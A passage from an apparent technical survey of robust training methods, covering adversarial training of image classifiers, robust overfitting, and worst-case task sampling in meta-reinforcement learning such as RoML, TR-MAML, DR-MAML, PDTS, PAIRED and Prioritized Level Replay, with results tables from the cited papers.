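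Whether the extra example helps or hurts depends on the inputs the model will be used on. Suppose the first input number has a mean square of 1, the second has a mean square of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. Then the extra example raises the mean squared error from 16 × 1 = 16 to 4 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 44. A third example that separated the first two parameters would bring the error to zero, so the increase comes from having too little data.

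On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labeled images. But Tsipras and colleagues had found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, and that this benefit disappeared as the dataset grew. The two findings may be compatible, since Raghunathan and colleagues mention theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the gap first widens with more data and then narrows.

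If the problem is too little data, unlabeled images might help. Robust self-training uses an ordinary model to label new images, then trains a second model adversarially on the old and new images together. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that this mostly removed the harm to generalization in an artificial curve-fitting problem. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it removes the harm completely for linear models with noise-free targets and unlimited unlabeled data, and they also test it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images.

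| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabeled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The new images improved both clean and robust accuracy, which moving along the TRADES curve can't do. They recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. But ordinary training also improved with the same images and was still 4.6 points ahead. Limited data therefore seem to account for a large part of the loss, but the experiment doesn't show whether even more images would remove the rest.

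Training against some attacks does not lower clean accuracy. When the attacker could only rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size, training on the worst of ten random alterations raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and reached 95.8% with the unlabeled images. Ordinary photographs also vary in angle and position, so training on these alterations probably helps the classifier with those photographs too.

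### Adversarial images that raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial images to improve accuracy on clean (unaltered) images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. But training only on adversarial images lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized network, from 81.7% to 78.2%. Xie and colleagues suspected that a mismatch between adversarial and clean images caused the drop.

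The mismatch matters because batch normalization relies on the mean and variance of the network's signals. If clean and altered images produce different signals, a shared mean and variance will suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, therefore gives each kind of image its own normalization:

1. Alter a batch of clean images with PGD, using the normalization for altered images.
2. Run the clean batch through the network with the main normalization, and the altered batch with the other one.
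3. Add the two losses and update the network. All its other parameters are shared.
4. After training, discard the normalization for altered images.

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the original series, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Larger networks gained more, with improvements of at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for those larger.

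The separate normalization seems to be important. Xie and colleagues also tried training without it, using altered images first and clean ones afterwards. This raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.3 points but left EfficientNet-B3 0.2 points below ordinary training.

The gains were larger on difficult images without adversarial perturbations. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose by 7.0 points to 44.7%. On images with their original textures removed, it rose by 4.8 points to 26.6%. Training on artificial hard cases therefore also improved accuracy on some hard cases of a different kind.

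These results are consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which limits how accurate a single model can be with and without an attacker at the same time. AdvProp aims only for accuracy without an attacker. It also used weaker attacks, with a perturbation limit of 1 to 4 instead of 8, and always trained on clean images as well.

The main drawback is the computation needed to create the altered images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that simply cutting AdvProp to 15 passes through the data severely reduced its accuracy, and proposed ways to get the same benefit with less computation.

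### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get much worse, after they fit the training data perfectly. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls, even though the loss on altered training images continues to drop.

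The table compares the highest robust accuracy during training with the average over the last five passes. The attacker's limit was 4 for ImageNet and 8 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
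| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures slightly overstate performance because Rice and colleagues picked the peak using the test results, but this effect is far too small to explain the drops.

Early stopping also changes how TRADES compares with plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that the original TRADES result on CIFAR-10, a robust error of 43.4%, depended on stopping early, and that the error rose to 50.6% when they trained to the end. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2%. Most of the ten-point advantage of TRADES in Raghunathan and colleagues' table may therefore come from when training stopped. TRADES still offers a direct way to adjust the balance between standard and robust accuracy.

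Rice and colleagues tried other remedies, including penalties on large parameters and several ways of varying the training images, but none worked better on its own than early stopping. Larger networks overfitted too. Combining early stopping with unlabeled images improved the best result, but accuracy then varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next. Early stopping helped for a different reason in the group DRO experiments, where long training made the weights irrelevant. In adversarial training, the hard versions of the images still affect the model at the end, but what it learns from them no longer carries over to new images.

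### Uneven effects across classes

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes work by Han Xu and colleagues (2021) showing that adversarial training can create severe differences in both clean and robust accuracy between groups of data. Average robust accuracy can therefore look acceptable even when one class has hardly any protection. Another study in the survey also found large gaps between classes in adversarially trained models. Adjusting the class weights during training to try to close these gaps lowered overall performance, much as group DRO often lowers average accuracy.

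### Attacks not used in training

Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained against a weak search method can learn to resist only that method. When they trained networks on images from a one-step attack with a large limit, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of alterations that the attack produces. The networks did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD.

Training against PGD carried over much better to other attacks with the same limit. The CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate against an attack that maximizes a different loss function, compared with 45.8% against PGD. Attacks made without access to the network were less effective. The network was 64.2% accurate on images altered to fool a separately trained copy, and 86.0% accurate on images altered to fool a copy with ordinary training, close to its 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images.

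Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients. When they started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all similar. Later attacks still exposed weaknesses in many defenses. The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. In a large comparison, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications had reported for almost every model.

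Resistance also depends on the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robust accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could make slightly larger changes. But it kept good accuracy against PGD when the limit applied to the combined size of all the changes instead of to each pixel. Developers should therefore not count on protection beyond the training limit.

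### Current scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench ranking with that of ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset, under the same attack limits as in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
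| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All three date from 2024, and the ranking includes no models from after that year, so these scores don't reflect later progress. All three use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training to make it more robust.

On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy are both well above the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than theirs. More training data contributed to this progress. A copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a 2023 model with 93.3% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy. Its developers added 50 million synthetic images to the 50,000 photographs in the original training set. But the networks had also become larger, so the scores alone don't show how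 much the extra data helped.

The last column of the table overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also differ in design from the adversarially trained ones. Bunzel therefore compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same design where possible. Adversarial training then lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models and rely on published accuracies from training runs that differed in other ways.

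The loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the robust system that now comes closest to the best ordinary model in clean accuracy trails it by 4.3 points. That system combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

New defenses still tend to lower clean accuracy somewhat. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an addition to adversarially trained networks that strengthens some internal signals and weakens others. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small network's accuracy against a combination of attacks by about five points but modestly lowered its clean accuracy.

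## Experiments on agents that must adapt to new tasks

Classifiers usually learn from a fixed set of examples, but an agent in a simulator can practice on as many new tasks as the trainer has time to run. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the agent must also work out which task it faces. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a controller that must adapt to each customer's cooling system. If the controller works poorly for a tenth of customers, others may decide not to buy it, even if its average performance is good.

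These experiments measure return, the total reward the agent collects. Greenberg and colleagues average the returns within each task before comparing tasks, so CVaR at level α is the mean return over the fraction α of tasks with the lowest averages. Suppose an agent gains 100 points in 99 of 100 attempts at a task and loses 1,000 in the other. Its average is 89, which may be too high for the task to count among the worst. This objective therefore protects against low average returns on hard tasks, but not necessarily against rare accidents in easy ones.

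### Training only on the worst tasks

The simplest way to raise CVaR is to run the agent on a batch of tasks, keep the worst fraction α, and apply the usual training step only to those. With 100 tasks and α = 0.05, training uses five runs and discards the other 95, so the update has about 20 times the variance it would have with all 100. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a trainer who knew the hard tasks in advance and ran only those would cut the variance by at least a factor of 20.

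Another problem affects ordinary reinforcement learning but not meta-RL. Many training methods make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than a reference value, called the baseline, and less likely otherwise. When the goal is to maximize the average return, the baseline affects only the noise in the update, not its average direction. Most advanced methods therefore use a second network, the critic, to compute a baseline that keeps the noise low.

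Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one task, so CVaR covers the worst attempts at it, and the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the trainer uses only the worst attempts, which had returns of 1 and 2, while all the others had at least 3. With a baseline of 0, both bad attempts look like successes and the update makes them more likely, whereas with a baseline of 3 they look like failures. Greenberg and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Tamar and colleagues that any baseline other than the cutoff biases the update and may reverse its direction.

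In meta-RL, the trainer keeps every attempt at a hard task, including the successful ones. Suppose the agent's return on such a task is either 5 or 1. Making the first outcome more likely makes the second less likely by the same amount, so with a baseline of b the average update is proportional to

(5 − b) − (1 − b) = 4.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that the baseline cancels out in general, because the agent can change how well it does on a task but not how often the task occurs. A trainer can therefore combine CVaR over tasks with any critic.

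The proof assumes that the trainer knows the agent's expected return on each task. Greenberg and colleagues estimated it in their experiments from a single run of a few episodes, so a task could rank among the worst through bad luck. Some of the bias can then come back, because the trainer is again partly selecting bad attempts.

### How RoML finds hard tasks

Greenberg and colleagues' main method, RoML (Robust Meta RL), uses a sampler that learns where the hard tasks are. Each round has six steps:

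1. Draw a batch of tasks from the sampler, except for a fixed share that comes from the original task distribution.
2. Run the agent on each task and record its return.
3. Apply the usual training step to the whole batch.
4. Give each task from the sampler a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability under the sampler, and each of the other tasks a weight of 1. Use the weights to estimate the return that marks off the worst fraction α of the original distribution.
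5. Find the return that marks off the worst fraction β of the batch, and take the higher of the two returns as the cutoff.
6. Refit the sampler to the tasks at or below the cutoff, using the same weights.

In most of the experiments on simulated robots, α was 0.05, β was 0.2, and a fifth of each batch came from the original distribution.

Step 5 lets the sampler approach the hard tasks in stages, because the worst 5% of one batch may be only a task or two. If the sampler could match its target exactly, it would draw from the worst 20% of tasks after the first refit. The worst fifth of the next batch would then be the worst 4% of the original distribution. That overshoots the 5% target, so the cutoff from step 4 would apply instead.

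The weights keep the original distribution as the sampler's reference. If the sampler draws heavy robots four times as often as they occur in that distribution, each one gets a weight of one quarter. Without the weights, the sampler would keep shifting toward the worst part of its own batches and become more and more extreme.

The weights don't affect the training step, so hard tasks count for more in training, and the agent may come to expect them more often than they occur in use.

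For a property such as body mass, the sampler has one adjustable number, which either leaves the draws uniform or tilts them toward one end of the range. The sampler can therefore generalize from a few tasks to a continuous range, but it can't favor both ends at once. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a suitable family of distributions, and that choosing one is difficult when tasks have no natural order.

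### The bridge and the longer route

In the bridge-crossing test mentioned earlier, rain made the bridge slippery and also directly lowered the agent's score while it crossed. The agent didn't know how hard it was raining but could infer this from what happened. Greenberg and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the goal was to do well in the worst 1% of weather.

The agent that risked crossing the bridge was trained for average return with VariBAD, a standard meta-RL method. Agents trained with RoML or on only the worst tasks of each batch took the longer, safer route. The RoML agent learned to do so much faster, as expected from the argument about wasted data.

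The sampler favored heavy rain mostly in the first half of training. Once the agent was taking the longer route, rain no longer affected it, and the sampler gradually returned to the original weather. The agent still avoided the bridge at the end of training, perhaps because it had stopped trying the bridge and so could not learn that crossing was usually safe. Temporary emphasis on hard tasks can therefore have a lasting effect on an agent, whereas the effect of reweighting a classifier's examples may disappear with long training.

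### Results on simulated robots

Greenberg and colleagues also trained a simulated cheetah to run, and a humanoid and a four-legged "ant" to walk. The tasks differed in target speed or position, in body mass, or in several physical properties at once. They added RoML to VariBAD in 12 environments and to PEARL, another meta-RL method, in six of them, without retuning either method. Each comparison used 30 training runs and 1,000 test tasks, so CVaR at α = 0.05 covers the worst 50 tasks.

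These are the 18 experiments mentioned earlier. Mean CVaR rose in all of them, and average return rose in five. Some of the CVaR gains, such as a rise from 1,140 to 1,141, were too small to distinguish from noise. The table shows three contrasting cases.

| Robot and what varied | Original method | CVaR without RoML | CVaR with RoML | Average without RoML | Average with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
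| Cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Cheetah, several body properties | PEARL | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

The milder objective from the theory of DRO gives one way to compare these trade-offs. It scores a model as (1 − b) times its average return plus b times its CVaR. RoML scores higher for any b on the cheetah with varying mass, but only for b above about 0.41 on the humanoid. In the last row, RoML gains 8 points of CVaR and loses 218 points of average return, so it scores higher only if b is above 0.96.

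The loss in the last row depends on the learning method as well as the tasks. On the same cheetah tasks with VariBAD, RoML raised the CVaR from 835 to 935 and lowered the average only from 1,616 to 1,582.

The simpler method of discarding all but the worst tasks failed completely on the cheetah. When the cheetah's mass varied, the method reached a CVaR of 38 and an average of 113. More training didn't help, so wasted data can't be the whole explanation. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the training batches were effectively too small. PAIRED, which chooses tasks by regret, also had a low CVaR in these environments.

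### Hard tasks chosen too early

To check whether the sampler needs to keep adapting, Greenberg and colleagues replaced it with a fixed list of tasks. The trainer drew 100 tasks at the start, kept the five with the lowest returns, and trained only on those. The table shows the CVaR on four versions of the cheetah. Ten randomly chosen physical properties varied in the last three.

| Cheetah version | Ordinary training | Five fixed hard tasks | RoML |
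|---|---|---|---|
| Several body properties | 835 | 839 | 935 |
| Ten properties, first set | 1,126 | 1,056 | 1,227 |
| Ten properties, second set | 1,536 | 1,340 | 1,697 |
| Ten properties, third set | 988 | 978 | 999 |

In three of the four versions, training repeatedly on the same hard tasks made the agent worse on hard tasks in general than training with no emphasis on them. Five tasks can't represent the whole range of hard ones, and the trainer chose them while the agent was still almost untrained. The experiment combined these two problems, so it doesn't show which did more harm. Greenberg and colleagues found that in some environments, they could tell hard tasks from easy ones only after the agent had learned a basic policy.

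Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai (2022), in *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling*, also found that favoring low-scoring tasks wasn't enough by itself. Their robots had to run at a target speed between 0 and 3, and high speeds were hardest. Their method sampled low-scoring tasks more often but left out the highest speeds for the first half of training and then added them gradually. Without this restriction, the ant robot scored lower at most speeds.

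The next table compares the full method with MAML, which looks for starting parameters that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. The last column is calculated from their averages over speeds of 0 to 3 and 0 to 5.

| Robot | Method | Highest score | Average, speeds 0–3 | Standard deviation, speeds 0–3 | Average, speeds 3–5 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | MAML | 87 | 44.5 | 34 | −151 |
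| Ant | Restricted sampling | 72 | 44.1 | 19 | −104 |
| Cheetah | MAML | 85 | 45.5 | 27 | −137 |
| Cheetah | Restricted sampling | 73 | 42.7 | 14 | −79 |

The averages over the training range hardly changed, but performance became much more even and carried over better to faster speeds. Performance on some ordinary tasks got much worse. For example, the cheetah's score for standing still, the slowest target, fell from about 49 to 13.

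### Training for the single worst task

Before these CVaR methods, *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) changed MAML to minimize the loss on the worst training task. Its method, TR-MAML, keeps a weight for every task, much like group DRO. After each batch, it adds a multiple of each task's loss to that task's weight, then moves the weights to the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1.

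For example, suppose three tasks start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 after adaptation. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the losses stay the same, a second update gives 0, 0 and 1. Group DRO multiplies its weights instead, so they can become very small but never reach zero.

Collins and colleagues tested TR-MAML on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each alphabet was a task, and each problem was to distinguish 5 or 20 of its characters after seeing one or five examples of each. They trained the models on 25 alphabets and tested them on those and on 20 new ones. The first column of accuracies weights each alphabet by how often MAML saw it in training.

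| Characters, examples of each | Method | Training alphabets, weighted average | Worst training alphabet | New alphabets, average | Worst new alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, one | MAML | 98.4% | 82.4% | 93.5% | 82.5% |
| 5, one | TR-MAML | 97.4% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| 20, one | MAML | 99.2% | 33.9% | 67.6% | 49.7% |
| 20, one | TR-MAML | 92.2% | 82.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| 20, five | MAML | 99.7% | 50.3% | 80.0% | 67.9% |
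| 20, five | TR-MAML | 98.5% | 94.6% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

In tests with 20 characters and one example of each, TR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst training alphabet by 48.5 points, but it also raised the error rate on the original mix from 0.8% to 7.8%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which alphabets people will use. On new alphabets, TR-MAML performed better even on average.

But these gains may not come from focusing on the worst task. MAML sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of different problems it could supply. An alphabet with 40 characters contains about 2.6 million times as many sets of 20 characters as an alphabet with 25, so MAML trained almost entirely on the largest alphabets. TR-MAML sampled all alphabets equally often. With sets of five characters, the ratio is only about 12, and TR-MAML didn't improve average performance on new alphabets. Collins and colleagues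 did not test MAML with equal sampling, which would have shown how much balancing alone contributes.

Another experiment tested the methods on fitting sine curves from a few points. The training set had 95 easy tasks with small amplitudes and five hard ones with large amplitudes, while the test tasks covered the full range of amplitudes evenly. With five points per curve, TR-MAML lowered the worst task's mean squared error from 3.89 to 2.82 and raised the average error slightly, from 1.02 to 1.09.

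### Training on the worst share of each batch

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, took the intermediate approach of minimizing CVaR. Their version of MAML, DR-MAML, measures the loss on each task in a batch after adaptation and trains only on the share of tasks with the highest losses. On the sine curves with α = 0.3, DR-MAML's average error was 0.89, lower than MAML's and TR-MAML's, and its worst-task error was 2.91, close to TR-MAML's.

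The average was lower because emphasizing hard curves, which were much more common in the test than in training, brought the training mix closer to the test mix. Wang and colleagues also suggest that this mismatch explains the improvement.

Selecting the worst share of tasks requires a loss cutoff, and estimating that cutoff from a small batch is unreliable. In *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced each loss in the batch with a small bell curve, added up the curves, and read the cutoff from the smooth result. They called the improved method DR-MAML+.

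The table compares the methods on mini-ImageNet, where the model had to distinguish five kinds of photographs after seeing one example of each. The experiment used eight training tasks and four new ones, with α set to 0.5.

| Method | Training tasks, average | Worst training task | New tasks, average | Worst new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| TR-MAML | 63.2% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
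| Group DRO weights | 67.0% | 56.6% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| DR-MAML | 70.2% | 63.4% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| DR-MAML+ | 70.4% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 47.2% |

Training on the worst half of the tasks in each batch beat training for the worst task alone, even on the worst task, and did not lower average performance. But most of the gain did not carry over to new tasks. DR-MAML+ was 15.8 points more accurate than MAML on the worst training task but only 2.5 points more accurate on the worst new task. The better cutoff made little difference, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the small batches.

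A less extreme objective did not always perform better. On Omniglot problems with 20 characters and one example of each, DR-MAML reached 57.9% accuracy on the worst training alphabet, compared with 33.9% for MAML and 82.4% for TR-MAML.

Lv and colleagues also trained an agent to navigate to unknown goals on a plane. DR-MAML+ raised the average return from −21.1 to −19.2, and the average over the worst half of the goals from −29.2 to −28.4. The average over the easier half must therefore have risen from −13.0 to −10.0, so training on the worst half helped the easier goals more. The gain on the hard goals was small compared with the variation between runs.

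Some of DR-MAML's advantage may come from evaluating more tasks. Lv and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates, so at α = 0.5 their methods had to evaluate twice as many tasks as MAML and discard half of them. When they applied the method to few-shot learning with CLIP, it improved accuracy but likewise needed more time and memory.

### Predicting which tasks will be hard

A trainer can avoid evaluating tasks only to discard them by predicting their difficulty. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduced a method for this, MPTS, which repeats four steps:

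1. Update a predictor with the latest tasks and the agent's loss on each.
2. Draw a pool of candidate tasks, larger than the training batch.
3. Predict the agent's loss on every candidate without running any of them.
4. Train the agent on the candidates with the highest scores, where the score combines the predicted loss with the uncertainty of the prediction.

A larger pool can hurt performance, even though the extra predictions used to find harder tasks take little compute. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of MPTS on a walking robot collapsed when the pool was eight times the size of the batch. The selected tasks came from a narrow part of the range.

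They prove that this happens whenever difficulty has a single peak. As the pool grows and the batch size stays fixed, the probability that every selected task lies close to the peak approaches 1. Suppose tasks are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and get harder toward 1. The selected tasks cover roughly the top half of the range if the pool is twice the size of the batch, the top eighth if it is eight times the size, and the top 1.6% if it is 64 times the size. The agent then hardly practices anything else. The predictor also gets no new results from the rest of the range, so its predictions may not reflect any decline in the agent's performance there.

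Qu and colleagues' method, PDTS, therefore scores whole batches instead of individual tasks. A batch's score is the sum of its predicted losses plus γ times the sum of the squared distances between its tasks. Suppose the trainer must pick two of three tasks, at positions 0.20, 0.90 and 0.91, with predicted losses of 5, 9 and 9.1. Without the distance term, the trainer picks the last two, which are nearly identical. With γ = 10 and each pair counted once, those two score about 18.1, while the first and third score 14.1 + 10 × 0.71² ≈ 19.1, so the trainer picks the first and third.

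PDTS also replaces the separate uncertainty score with randomness. In each round, it draws one plausible set of difficulties from the predictor and selects tasks as if those difficulties were correct. Tasks with uncertain predictions sometimes look very hard in these draws, so the agent tries them. This method needs only one prediction per candidate, which reduces the computation for large pools.

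With a pool 64 times the batch size, PDTS achieved a mean return on the worst 10% of tasks that was more than 15% higher than the other methods' in nearly all the meta-RL tests. Its average return was comparable to or better than that of ordinary training. Qu and colleagues also tested domain randomization, in which an agent trains under varied simulator settings and must handle new ones without further learning. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, PDTS beat ordinary training by 73% on the worst 10% of settings. It also performed best when the engine was stronger or weaker than any in training.

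An experiment compared PDTS with RoML on two versions of the cheetah, using PEARL as the learning method. The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.05.

| What varied | PEARL alone | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several body properties | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

RoML's gains over PEARL, 8 and 79 points, are close to the 8 and 71 that Greenberg and colleagues measured on the same tasks. PDTS gained much more, 146 and 178 points. RoML's small CVaR gain on the first version came with a 13% drop in average return. Qu and colleagues did not give average returns for this comparison, so the table doesn't show whether PDTS avoids such a drop.

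### Out-of-date predictions

Which tasks are hardest can change with every update. Suppose the agent has a loss of 5 on one task and 4 on another. After it trains on the first, its loss there falls to 3, so the second task is now the harder one. A predictor fitted to the earlier results would still rank the first task as harder.

Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, show that this lag can add an error that is proportional to the learning rate and that more data can't remove. They instead train the predictor to use the tasks and losses from one round to predict the losses in the next. To make up for small batches, it learns from the three most recent pairs of rounds, with less weight on older ones.

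The experiments compare several ways of emphasizing hard tasks. The table gives the mean return on the worst 10% of tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Cheetah, speed | Walker, speed | Reaching arm | LunarLander | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −209.9 | −34.2 | −31.1 | 185.5 | 70.1 |
| CVaR | −195.5 | −26.0 | −26.5 | 96.8 | 72.9 |
| Group DRO | −206.4 | −42.8 | −30.7 | 93.7 | 70.2 |
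| MPTS | −184.0 | −27.9 | −33.2 | 251.8 | 75.7 |
| Look-ahead predictor | −180.2 | −1.5 | −27.8 | 265.8 | 78.3 |

On LunarLander, CVaR training and group DRO had about half the worst-case return of ordinary training, although they are meant to improve the worst cases. Qu and colleagues also saw these methods do poorly there, and suspect that the methods explored too few tasks. On the reaching arm, MPTS was slightly worse than ordinary training, but the difference was well within the noise.

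The look-ahead predictor had the best result in every column except the reaching arm, where CVaR training was slightly ahead. On LunarLander it also beat PDTS, whether the trainer chose only the hardest tasks or favored diversity. MPTS still did worse when given the same three rounds of history, so most of the improvement seems to come from predicting the next round. On the walker, training with the look-ahead predictor took 8% longer than ordinary training, compared with 7% for MPTS and 34% for the CVaR method.

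## Experiments on choosing tasks by regret, learnability or an easy-to-hard order

RoML and the later predictors pick out tasks on which the agent scores badly. This is a problem when some tasks are impossible, because practice can't improve the agent's score on them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied an adversary, a separate learning program that builds mazes for an agent by placing the walls, the start and the goal. If the adversary's reward rises as the agent's falls, it tends to build mazes with an unreachable goal.

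*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect. The trainer stored the mazes with the lowest returns and trained the agent on them. About 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ones. The agent did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because it so rarely received a reward to learn from.

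Two common alternatives to choosing the task with the lowest return are to choose the one with the highest regret or the one with the highest learnability. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. In the table, success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0.

| Task | Agent's average return | Best possible return | Regret | Learnability |
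|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the agent usually fails | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the task with the lowest return selects the impossible one, while choosing by regret or learnability selects the solvable one. If the agent never solved the solvable task, that task's regret would rise to 1 and its learnability would fall to 0. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It is easier to measure than regret because it depends only on the agent's own attempts, while regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown.

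### Estimating regret with a second agent

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates the best possible return by training a second agent. They call the agent they want to use the protagonist and the other one the antagonist. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The trainer estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
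4. The trainer updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In an impossible maze, both agents get no reward, so the adversary gets none. If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary gets the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The mazes should therefore get harder gradually as the protagonist improves.

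If the protagonist, antagonist and adversary reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the protagonist's highest regret over all mazes is as low as it can be. Suppose every success gives a return between 0.9 and 1, and every failure a return between 0 and 0.1. An agent that succeeds on every solvable task then has a regret of at most 0.1 on any task, while an agent that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 0.8 on it. Minimizing the highest regret therefore produces an agent that succeeds on every solvable task, provided that a single agent can do so.

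Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on difficult mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the return-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither maze.

In another experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the return-minimizing adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. Under PAIRED, the task remained solvable without a manual limit on the adversary.

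PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. If both the protagonist and the antagonist fail a solvable maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

### Replaying tasks with large prediction errors

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) only needs a simulator that can generate random tasks, called levels, and return to an earlier one. It doesn't need a second agent or control over how levels are built. After each attempt at a level, PLR scores the level by the average size of the errors made by the critic, the network that predicts the agent's return.

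They reason that these errors are small on tasks the agent has mastered, and also on tasks far beyond its abilities, because the critic correctly predicts failure there. The errors should be largest on tasks the agent is just starting to solve.

PLR mixes new tasks with replays of old ones. It chooses each replay with probability

(1 − ρ) × (probability based on score) + ρ × (probability based on time since the last attempt).

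The score-based probability is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the task with the largest errors has rank 1. In the main experiments, ρ and β were both 0.1, so the top-ranked task had about a 90% chance of being the next replay. Each attempt updates the task's score, so another task can soon rank first. The gains occurred only when the sampler used both scores and time since the last attempt. Without the time term, a task's score could stay out of date indefinitely.

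Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. PLR raised the average test return by 28% relative to uniform sampling, with statistically significant gains in ten games. The return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze. A method that varies the images shown to the agent raised the average by 30%, and the two methods combined raised it by 76%.

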